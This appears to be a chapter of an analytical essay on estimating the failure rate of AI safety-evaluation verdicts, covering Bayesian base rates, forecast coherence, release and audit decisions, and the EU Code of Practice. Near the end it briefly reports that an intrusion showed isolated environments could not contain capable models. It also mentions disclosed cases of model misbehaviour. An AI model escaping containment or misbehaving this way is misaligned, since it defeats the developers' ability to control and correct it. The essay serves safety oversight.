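Even with the right group, someone has to turn the facts about a case into a probability. Imrey and Dawid state that, across many areas of health and behaviour, statistical formulas have usually matched or beaten experts at this. They cite Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which reviewed the evidence, and later work by Grove and colleagues (2000). They suggest that people may be too ready to see a story in the facts.

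The evidence on violence itself is less clear. Imrey and Dawid cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found mixed results for tools like the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, and later work that found signs that the studies' results were biased depending on who wrote them. They also warn against judging by anecdotes, because people are more likely to hear about cases where an expert did better than the formula than cases where the expert did worse.

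This research compares experts with formulas that use facts about the case, not with a single base rate. The difference in accuracy is large. Giving all 618 offenders the overall rate of 31% would produce a Brier score of 0.214. Giving each offender the rate for his category would produce 0.171, although this overstates the tool's accuracy because the rates come from the same offenders. The success of formulas is therefore weak evidence that a base rate of failure would beat an evaluator who has studied the model. In the replication projects, traders who could read the studies could tell strong findings from weak ones, which a single base rate can't do.

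A forecaster can use a simple formula that combines a group's failure rate with one developer's record. Nobody has enough data to build a much more detailed formula for safety verdicts. In 2013 Hart and Cooke fitted one with four variables to 90 offenders, of whom only 16 had reoffended, and its estimates were very uncertain. Confirmed reversals of AI verdicts are probably even rarer than reoffending was in that group.

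### Combining the group with the case

Suppose verdicts fail 10% of the time for a typical developer, and the forecaster gives this rate as much weight as a record of 2 failures in 20 models. This is her *prior*, her estimate before she looks at the developer in question. That developer has issued verdicts on six models, and three have failed. She adds the two records together:

$$\frac{2+3}{20+6} = \frac{5}{26} = 19\%.$$

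The result lies between the group's 10% and the developer's own 50%. It is closer to the group's rate because six models are weak evidence, and some developers with a true rate of 10% will have bad luck. If $m$ is the group's rate, $k$ is the number of models the prior is worth, and $x$ of the developer's $n$ verdicts have failed, the general formula is

$$\frac{km+x}{k+n} = \frac{k}{k+n}\,m + \frac{n}{k+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n}.$$

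Here the group's rate gets 20/26 of the weight, or 77%, and the developer's own record gets the other 23%. As the developer releases more models, its own record counts for more. After 60 models with 30 failures, the estimate would be 32/80, or 40%.

The weight $k$ depends on how much developers differ, not on how many models are in the group's record. A record of 2,000 models could establish the average of 10% very precisely, but if some developers have a rate of 1% and others 40%, that average is a poor guide to any one of them. If developers' true rates follow a beta distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the usual assumption for this method, then $k = m(1-m)/v - 1$. The table applies this formula to the developer with 3 failures in 6.

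| Standard deviation of developers' true rates | Weight of the prior, $k$ | Estimate for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 models | 12% |
| 6.5 points | 20 models | 19% |
| 13.4 points | 4 models | 34% |

The correlation between the failures of two verdicts from the same developer is $1/(k+1)$. A correlation of 0.2, used in several earlier examples, corresponds to $k$ = 4. Estimating $k$ requires records from several developers, so for now a forecaster must choose a value by judgment and show how the answer changes with it. Even if $k$ is exactly 20, the developer's true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 36%.

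An example in Dawid suggests another way to picture the calculation. An urn starts with 2 red balls, which stand for failures, and 18 green ones. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After three reds and three greens, the urn holds 5 red balls out of 26. In the urn, each failure makes the next one more likely, whereas the forecaster may believe that the developer has a fixed failure rate that she is gradually learning. Both assumptions lead to the same forecast, so she doesn't have to choose between them. Neither fits a developer that repairs its tests after every failure, because its older failures should then count for less.

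Failures with a shared cause should also count for less. If one broken grader caused all three failures, the six verdicts might count as only three independent ones. Treating half of those three as failures would give an estimate of 3.5/23, or 15%.

The forecaster can then add evidence about the model itself, but she must not count anything twice. The 19% is already a failure rate among models that received reassuring verdicts, so this model's results on the usual tests add no new evidence. The result of an additional test would. Suppose the model passes one with the same 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the test in the earlier example, and that the new test's mistakes are unrelated to those of the usual tests. The odds of failure would fall from 5:21 to 5:63, and the probability from 19% to about 7%.

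### When one fact should override the group

Sometimes a single fact about an individual makes the group's rate irrelevant. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, but every attendant wore a uniform. She ignored the fact that Franklin wasn't wearing one, which was much better evidence of whether he worked there than his race was.

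Imrey and Dawid similarly doubt that many people would ignore an offender's physical incapacity because a formula leaves it out. Likewise, a model that can only transcribe speech can't write a cyberattack, however often its developer's other verdicts fail. A fact can also override the rate in the other direction. If testers learn that their grader never examined half of a model's attempts, as happened in the airline tests that Liu rechecked, the rate for properly graded evaluations no longer applies.

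Such a fact should change the probability greatly, and the group's record should not already reflect it. The record usually already reflects an evaluator's confidence in her team, because the teams behind earlier failed verdicts were probably confident too. A repaired test deserves some weight only if someone has shown that it catches the hazard it used to miss.

Mossman accepts that facts outside a formula can matter, but thinks anyone who adjusts its estimates should have to show that the adjustments improve them. A developer could test the adjustments by recording two probabilities for each verdict before the outcome is known, one from the simple formula and one after the evaluator's changes. If the adjusted probabilities have the better Brier score over many verdicts, evaluators should get more freedom to depart from the formula.

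## Checking that rates and verdicts agree

A developer that records a probability of failure for every verdict can add up the probabilities and compare the total with its forecast for the whole group. It can do this the day it issues the verdicts, because the check doesn't depend on how they turn out. Probabilities are *coherent* when they agree with one another under the rules of probability. If they don't agree, at least one of them is wrong.

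### The adding-up check

Suppose a forecaster gives ten reassuring verdicts a 1% chance of reversal within a year and ten others a 5% chance. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so her expected number of reversals is the sum of her probabilities:

$$\sum_i p_i = 10 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.05 = 0.6,$$

or 3% of the 20. If she also expects 15% of the verdicts to reverse, which is three, her forecasts are incoherent.

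She can't explain the gap by saying that failures share causes, because correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number of reversals. It changes how much that number varies, and therefore the chance of seeing any.

| How the reversals are related | Chance of at least one | Average number when there are any | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two never happen in the same year | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
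| Independent | 46% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| As many as possible happen together | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |

The 46% is $1 - 0.99^{10} \times 0.95^{10}$. In the last row, the ten riskier verdicts all reverse together with a probability of 5%, and in a fifth of those cases the other ten reverse too.

The two forecasts may still be consistent if they are about different things. The 15% might be her estimate of false negatives, which would match 3% reversed if she thinks one in five comes to light within a year. She might also have meant 15% as the figure for a bad year, not an average one.

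### Subgroups, time windows and conditions

The same arithmetic applies to parts of the group. If she expects reversals in 2% of 12 biology verdicts and 10% of 8 cybersecurity verdicts, she expects 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04 reversals among the 20 verdicts, or 5.2%. Any other overall rate would contradict her subgroup forecasts. This works only for subgroups that don't overlap. She can't add the forecast for cybersecurity verdicts to the forecast for one developer's verdicts, because she would count that developer's cybersecurity verdicts twice.

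She can also compare her forecasts across time windows. A verdict can't be more likely to reverse within six months than within a year. If she gives it a 2% chance for the first six months and 5% for the whole year, 3% remains for the second half. After six months without a reversal, the chance for the rest of the year is 3/98, or 3.1%. If she still says 5% then, she should be able to name something she has learned since her first forecast. She can check capability thresholds the same way, since a model that OpenAI rated below High can't be more likely to be Critical than to be High or above.

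Forecasts that depend on a condition must also fit the total. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that someone will find a serious fault in a test behind all 20 verdicts. She expects 21% of the verdicts to reverse if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall rate should then be

$$0.10 \times 21\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 3\%,$$

which matches her individual forecasts. She can't get to 15% by supposing that the fault is worse than she thought, because even if it reversed every verdict the overall rate would be only 10.9%. To defend 15%, she has to make the fault more likely or expect more reversals without it.

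### Trusting every verdict and expecting an error

A developer may say that it stands behind each of its verdicts but expects some to be wrong. Philosophers call this apparent contradiction the *preface paradox*. Makinson (1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book, but also believes that at least one is false, because readers found mistakes in his earlier books. His beliefs can't all be true, but Makinson considers him rational because he has learned from experience.

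Most of the difficulty goes away once the author states how sure he is. If he is 99% sure of each of 300 statements in the book, he should expect three errors, and if the errors are independent there is a 95% chance of at least one. He can therefore reasonably trust each statement while apologising in the preface for probable errors.

In the same way, a developer that is 95% sure of each of 20 verdicts should expect one to be wrong. It could even be certain that exactly one is wrong, as long as it had no idea which. But the paradox doesn't justify the forecaster who expects three reversals when their individual forecasts imply 0.6. Nor does it justify expecting an error while being completely certain of each verdict, because probabilities of 100% imply no expected errors. Most of the Konstanz students were incoherent in this way when they doubted that all their "100% confident" answers were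 right. Their doubt was sensible, so they should have been less certain of the individual answers.

### Betting against incoherent forecasts

The standard argument that coherence matters uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", where he mentioned it only in passing.

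Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell any bet at a price that matches her probabilities. For each of the 20 verdicts, a trader buys a ticket from her that pays $1 if the verdict reverses. Ten tickets cost 1 cent each and ten cost 5 cents each, so he pays 60 cents. He then sells her a contract that pays $1 per reversal. She pays $3 for it because she expects three reversals. If $k$ verdicts reverse, she owes him $k$ dollars on the tickets and he owes her $k$ dollars on the contract. These payments cancel for every $k$, so he keeps $2.40 whether or not the reversals are correlated.

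A forecaster can also lose money by planning to change her mind in a predictable way. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) works through a case with three bets, and the same prices work for a safety verdict. Suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance that outsiders will find a fault in a test. She now says that, if they do, a verdict based on the test will have a 50% chance of being reversed, but she will say 60% once the fault is public. A trader who knows this sells her, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if outsiders find a fault. He also buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the verdict is reversed, and they agree to cancel this sale if no fault is found. If none is found, she loses the 2 cents she paid for the first bet. If one is found, she gains 8 cents on that bet but loses 10 by buying the ticket back for 60, so she is again down 2 cents. She avoids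 this loss if she moves to 60% only because she has learned something beyond the fault's existence.

Philosophers disagree about what such arguments establish, and an evaluator can refuse to bet. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a result that doesn't depend on betting. It covers every *proper* scoring rule, meaning any rule, such as the Brier score, that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real probabilities. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome, whereas no set of forecasts outscores a coherent set in every possible outcome.

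For example, take someone who gives a verdict a 10% chance of reversal within six months but only 6% within a year. Changing both figures to 8% reduces the total squared error whatever happens:

| What happens | Error with 10% and 6% | Error with 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal within a year | 0.0136 | 0.0128 |
| Reversal in the second six months | 0.8936 | 0.8528 |
| Reversal in the first six months | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |

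The theorem guarantees that at least one coherent set is better, but others may be worse. Changing both figures to 10% would also make them coherent, but the error would rise to 0.02 if the verdict held.

The trader's guaranteed profit can serve as a measure of how incoherent a set of forecasts is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the measure as the most he can be sure of winning per dollar staked:

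$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecaster's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative if he bets against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The trader picks the stakes that maximize his worst-case profit. Andrews and Sarkar show that, to make the forecasts coherent, at least one of them has to change by $\ell$ or more, and none has to change by more than $\ell$.

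If we let the trader also bet on the share of reversals, the forecaster with 20 verdicts has an $\ell$ of 0.06. The trader stakes half a dollar on the tickets and half a dollar against the 15%, and wins half of the 12-point gap, or 6 cents. She could repair her forecasts by changing each one by 6 points, raising 1% to 7% and 5% to 11%, and lowering the overall 15% to 9%.

### How coherent language models are

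Language models can now compete with expert human forecasters, so a developer might well ask one to forecast its verdicts. Early models often gave incoherent forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini with ten checks. One checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another checked whether the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both A and B. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed the check on opposites 58% of the time and the conditional check 41% of the time.

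Models that did better on the conditional check also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. So only some kinds of coherence were a fair guide to accuracy among those models.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, most of them much newer, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They gave each model 60 days of returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. They asked each of the 14 resulting questions in a separate session, as if 14 users had asked. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A trader who staked a third of a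 dollar on each of the three bets at these odds would be certain to win 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). These profits aren't directly comparable with the 6 cents in the 20-verdict example, because the measure depends on which questions the forecaster answers. Adding a question can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

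The incoherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. In experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, putting all 14 questions in one request almost eliminated it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Irrelevant remarks could make the incoherence ten times worse, and one of the most harmful was a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%".

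The model's forecasts became more coherent when the researchers told it how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when they told it to count the past returns itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgment. A developer that tells a model to start from the base rate can't assume that its forecasts will be coherent. Stock returns are very different from safety verdicts, but anyone who asks a model about each of 20 verdicts in a separate chat, and about the overall rate in another, should expect the overall rate not to match the individual answers.

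### Choosing which forecast to change

If the forecaster decides that her 15% is right and her individual forecasts are too low, she can raise them to match in several ways.

| Adjustment | Ten safer verdicts | Ten riskier verdicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Multiply all the odds by about 6 | 6% | 24% | 15% |
| Multiply all the probabilities by 5 | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Add 12 percentage points | 13% | 17% | 15% |

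Banks face the same choice when they adjust borrowers' estimated chances of default to match an expected overall rate. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, points out that the problem has no single solution without an assumption about how the new borrowers differ from the old ones. Multiplying every probability by the same factor is simple but can push some above 100%. A factor of five, for example, would turn a verdict's 30% chance of reversal into 150%.

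Multiplying the odds never goes above 100%. Each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{c\,p_i}{1 - p_i + c\,p_i},$$

with the same factor $c$ for every verdict, chosen so that the new probabilities add up to the target. By Bayes' rule, a change in the base rate multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, provided that hazardous and harmless models each look to the evaluator as they did before. The method therefore makes sense if she thinks that only the mix of models has changed.

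Political analysts call this the *logit shift*. They use it after an election, when they know how many people in a district voted for a party but not which people. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) shows that, if people vote independently, the shift closely approximates each person's exact probability given the known total. The approximation is close even for the 20 verdicts. If verdicts reversed independently and exactly three did, the exact probabilities would be 5.5% and 24.5%, while the shift gives 5.8% and 24.2%.

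But the forecaster has only predicted that three verdicts will reverse, and the reversals may share a cause. Applying a single factor to every forecast also can't correct a mistake about one kind of case. Rosenman and Olivella give the example of Democrats' unexpectedly poor results among Hispanic voters in 2020. If the forecaster expects more reversals because she distrusts one cybersecurity test, she should raise the forecasts only for the verdicts that used it. Every adjustment in the table keeps her ranking of the verdicts, so none will help if she has mistaken the risky verdicts for the safe ones.

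The 15% may be what should change instead. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the problem with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these forecasts consistent is to set both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it moves the first forecast away from the correct value.

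Whether she should change the 15% or her individual forecasts depends on the evidence behind each. Suppose the 15% comes from a record of 20 similar verdicts, three of which reversed. If probabilities like hers had been correct for those verdicts and the reversals were independent, the chance of three or more reversals would have been only 2%. With the shared fault described earlier, it would have been about 8%. The record is therefore a reason to raise her individual forecasts, though a weaker one if failures share causes. If the 15% is only an impression, it deserves less weight, because people's estimates of totals can be biased too. A good record for her earlier individual forecasts would then be a reason to lower the 15%.

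Tests on language models support considering the reasons behind forecasts when reconciling them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, using both the numbers and the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced most measures of incoherence by more than 80%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of numbers eliminated the incoherence but improved the score by just 2.8%. A language model without the training also produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but their score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues found in 2024 that repairing a model's forecasts with arithmetic alone made them more coherent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

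### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

When several evaluators forecast the same verdicts, a developer could give more weight to each evaluator whose own forecasts are consistent with each other. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to combine forecasts when some people's are inconsistent in this way, or incoherent, and when some people answer only some of the questions, as evaluators might if they know only some of the models. Later methods find the coherent probabilities nearest to each person's answers and give less weight to people whose answers are further from them.

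In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) report that coherence weighting gave results up to 30% better than a plain average. Their 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different measure of error and found that weighting reduced it by up to 21.4%. The reduction was up to 38.0% in another set of experiments, where people had to combine statistics using Bayes' rule. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting also improved accuracy outside the laboratory, on nearly half a million forecasts about the 2008 American presidential election.

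In the students' data, weighting helped more when related statements were far apart than when they came one after another. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying, while someone who is guessing will have forgotten the earlier guess. When the statements are next to each other, anyone who understands the rule can make the numbers fit. For the check to be informative, a developer should therefore collect the individual and aggregate forecasts at different times, and let evaluators compare and revise them only afterwards.

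Even then, coherence is weak evidence of knowledge. In the experiments with statistics, four people answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent by accident and badly wrong, yet methods that strongly favoured coherence sometimes gave them a lot of weight. In the general-knowledge data, people's coherence on other topics did little to predict their accuracy on a given topic.

An evaluator who gives every safety verdict a 1% chance of failing and expects 1% of them to fail is coherent, like a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. Another evaluator who says 15% for each verdict and 15% overall is equally coherent. Both could be wrong about the rate and about which models are dangerous. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

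A developer could also pass the check by cutting its aggregate forecast from 15% to 3%. If the 15% came from a record of past reversals, this would discard the developer's best evidence that the individual forecasts were too low. The developer should keep its original aggregate and individual forecasts, with the reasons for each, and compare their accuracy with that of the revised ones once it knows which verdicts failed.

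## Using failure rates in decisions to deploy

A developer whose forecasts agree with one another still has to decide what to release. In making that decision, it treats the failure rate as the chance that a model has a hazard its evaluation missed.

### One release decision

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 units to the developer and its users. If the model is hazardous and has no extra safeguards, the harm costs 200. Safeguards, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, cost 3 and prevent 90% of that loss. If $p$ is the chance that the model is hazardous, the average value of releasing it is

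$$10 - 200p \text{ without safeguards}, \qquad 7 - 20p \text{ with them.}$$

Withholding the model is worth 0.

| Chance of a hazard | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6.8 | Release without safeguards |
| 7.7% | −5.4 | 5.5 | Release with safeguards |
| 20% | −30 | 3 | Release with safeguards |
| 50% | −90 | −3 | Withhold |

An evaluator who trusts her team's tests might put the chance that a model is hazardous despite passing at 1% and release it without safeguards. In the earlier example, six of the 78 models that passed were hazardous. If she starts from that base rate, the chance is 7.7% and she should add safeguards.

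She doesn't need a precise failure rate, because safeguards are the best choice at any rate between 1.7% and 35%. The developer with three failures in six verdicts had an estimated rate of 19%, with a plausible range of 7% to 36%, so the decision is the same across almost all of that range.

She may not know whether to believe her own estimate of 1% or the base rate of 7.7%. If she leaves the safeguards off and the base rate is right, she does 10.8 units worse than if she had added them. If she adds them and her estimate is right, she does 1.2 units worse than if she had left them off. She should therefore add them unless she is at least 90% sure that her own estimate is right.

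This calculation counts everyone's losses, but a developer may bear only some of them. If it pays for 5% of the harm, it loses 10 instead of 200 from a hazard without safeguards, and it does better leaving them off until the chance of a hazard reaches 33%. A more accurate failure rate won't change that incentive. A regulator would have to require safeguards or make the developer pay for more of the damage.

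The calculation can include a larger loss for hazards that could kill thousands, though some people would reject it for such hazards because one catastrophe is too many for an average to matter. If a hazard without safeguards causes a loss of 20,000, releasing the model with safeguards is worth $7 - 2{,}000p$, so the developer should withhold it unless the chance of a hazard is below 0.35%. A base rate of 7.7% is then a strong reason not to release the model.

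The objection does expose a limit on what past verdicts can prove. By the rule of three, a developer would need more than 850 independent verdicts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.35%. Past verdicts can therefore show that a catastrophic risk is too high, but a developer realistically won't have enough of them to show that the risk is low enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that irreversible harms would remove the feedback that let other industries learn from accidents. The case for releasing a model that poses such a risk has to come from strong evidence about the model and its safeguards.

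### Choosing which models to audit

Suppose a regulator can audit only ten of the 78 models that passed, and that an audit always finds a hazard if there is one. If she picks the ten at random, she will find 0.8 hazards on average and has a 43% chance of finding none. Knowing the exact failure rate doesn't help her choose which models to audit, because for that she needs someone who can tell riskier models from safer ones.

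The table shows what different amounts of discrimination would add, both to her audit and to the release decisions if there were no audit.

| What evaluators know | Hazards found in ten audits | Best release decisions without an audit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 6 of the 78 are hazardous | 0.8 on average | Safeguards on all 78 | 426 |
| Also which ten models include three of the hazards | 3 | Safeguards on all 78 | 426 |
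| Also which ten models include five of the hazards | 5 | Withhold those ten, release 68 without safeguards | 480 |
| Exactly which six are hazardous | 6 | Withhold six, release 72 without safeguards | 720 |

Evaluators who thought the chance was 1% for every model would release all 78 without safeguards, for a total of −420 units. Learning the correct rate raises the total by 846 units. Picking out ten models that include five of the hazards adds only 54 more, although it makes the audit more than six times as productive. In the second row, telling the models apart helps the auditor but changes no release decision, because the risk in both groups stays between 1.7% and 35%. It could be worth much more if the outcomes were valued differently.

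Auditing only the riskiest models gives a misleading estimate of the failure rate. If five of the ten riskiest models that passed an evaluation are hazardous, it doesn't follow that half of all models that passed are. A random sample avoids this bias, although ten models give a very uncertain estimate. A regulator who wants to find hazards and also measure the rate should audit some of the riskiest models and some chosen at random, and report the two sets of results separately.

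### Decisions that need only the rate

Some decisions apply to a whole group of models, so a developer can make them without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

Suppose outside testers re-examine 20 earlier models with better methods, and 19 of them score at most 12 points higher than the developer measured. A developer that treats 80% on this test as a sign of danger could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold to 68%. If new models resemble the old ones, the lower threshold would catch about 19 in 20 of those whose true score is 80% or more. It would also flag more harmless models.

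**Monitoring and response.** A developer that expects some of its verdicts to be wrong can hire people to watch for trouble and deal with it. The average number of failures is a poor guide to how many people it needs. In the earlier example with an occasional bad year, a team prepared for the average of five failures would face about 25 in the bad year. The team may also have to meet short reporting deadlines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

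**Insurance.** With safeguards, the expected loss in the release example is 1.5 units per model, or about 120 for all 78. An insurer could base a premium on that figure, adding something for the chance that many models fail together. But if developers insure only the models they worry about, the insured models will fail more often than average, and the insurer will need to judge models individually.

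A careful developer might object that other companies' failures would raise its estimated failure rate. In the group with a 10% failure rate, which the forecaster gave the same weight as a record of 20 models, a developer with six verdicts and no failures gets an estimate of 2/26, or 7.7%. It would need more than 100 verdicts without a failure to get below 1.7%. Some of this caution is justified, since a careless developer could also have six successes in a row. But a careful developer should have a faster way to show that it differs from the group. If its model passed two more tests with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors were independent of each other and of the earlier tests, the chance of a hazard would fall from 7.7% to 0.9%. The developer would first have to establish that the tests are that accurate, for example by planting hazards.

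**Limits on total risk.** A regulator or company can also cap the combined risk from all releases. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, cites a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose 7.7% of released models are hazardous, and each hazardous one has a 5% chance of leading to such damage within the year. If the risks from each model are independent, a developer could release 27 models in a year and stay within the limit. If 20% are hazardous, it could release only 10.

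Suppose a developer limits the chance of at least one failure in a year. If failures cluster, that chance is lower for the same average failure rate, so the developer could release more models, even though a bad year would do more damage. The limit should therefore also cover the chance of several failures at once.

### What the EU Code requires

Developers of the most capable models can sign the European Commission's Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate". Signatories must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, usually with measurable tiers of capability. They may release a model only if its risks are acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

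A failure rate could help set that margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. This is the closest any rule discussed here comes to requiring a record of past verdicts and outcomes. But because it is only an example, a developer could comply without keeping such a record. METR's template is similarly tentative, describing its margin for incomplete elicitation as "perhaps based on historical precedent".

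The Code also requires developers to gather information that isn't about any particular model, and suggests past incidents as one source. This encourages an outside view. Developers may use what the Code calls "aggregate forecasts", which combine estimates of when their models will reach the next risk tier. These don't forecast how many verdicts will fail.

A comparison with an earlier model plays a larger part in the provision on "similarly safe or safer models". A developer may choose a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. A new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

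1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. It has no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for those two models.

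Inferring that a model is safe because it resembles a reference model is reasonable if the reference model is safe, because a weaker version of a harmless model is probably harmless too. But the comparison group contains only one model, and one verdict without a known failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The argument therefore depends entirely on how similar the models are and how well the reference model was tested. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having undergone the full assessment.

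The provision also makes verdicts depend on one another. If the verdict on Opus proves wrong, the developer loses its grounds for the verdicts on Sonnet and Haiku as well. Under the Code, the developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

Developers might choose a flattering comparison. The Code limits this by ruling out a reference model that scores clearly lower than the new one, although developers still have some choice of benchmarks. They would have more freedom in choosing which past verdicts to use for a failure rate. In the release example, a company that wanted to avoid safeguards would need a rate below 1.7%, and might find a group of eight similar verdicts with no failures. A regulator could discourage this by using the upper end of the plausible range, which is 31% for no failures in eight verdicts. That would disadvantage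 new developers with short records, so the regulator might instead require every company to name its comparison groups before testing begins.

### Company frameworks and outside auditors

Companies' rules often lack a standard for judging a failure rate. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. A company with such a framework could learn that 7.7% of its verdicts are wrong and not know whether to change anything.

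The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice. Low scores may also reflect how young the field is. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, possibly because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6.

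California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. Because the fine is for breaking the company's own commitments, a developer that carefully follows a vague framework might not be fined even if its judgment about a model's safety proves wrong.

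OpenAI has recently put more weight on protections that don't require it to know which evaluation verdicts are wrong. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection, including isolated environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. It did this after the Hugging Face intrusion showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Monitoring can catch hazards that an evaluation missed, although it may miss some of the same ones.

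Outside auditors could measure how often verdicts fail. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they have also committed to minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

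None of these rules appears to require a record that matches past verdicts with their outcomes. Several of them do produce parts of one.

| Existing record | What it contains | What a failure rate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports under the EU Code | Why the developer considers each model's risks acceptable, and later changes to that reasoning | A decision on which changes contradict the original verdict |
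| Evaluation records under the EU Code, kept for at least ten years | Methods and results of the tests | New tests with better methods |
| Incident reports under the EU Code, kept for at least five years | Serious incidents, their causes and any failed safeguards | Hazards that have not caused an incident |
| OpenAI's reports of model misalignment | Unexpected or concerning behaviour | A list of all verdicts, including those that held |

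The last row refers to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which the company disclosed its six cases of misbehaviour in September 2026.

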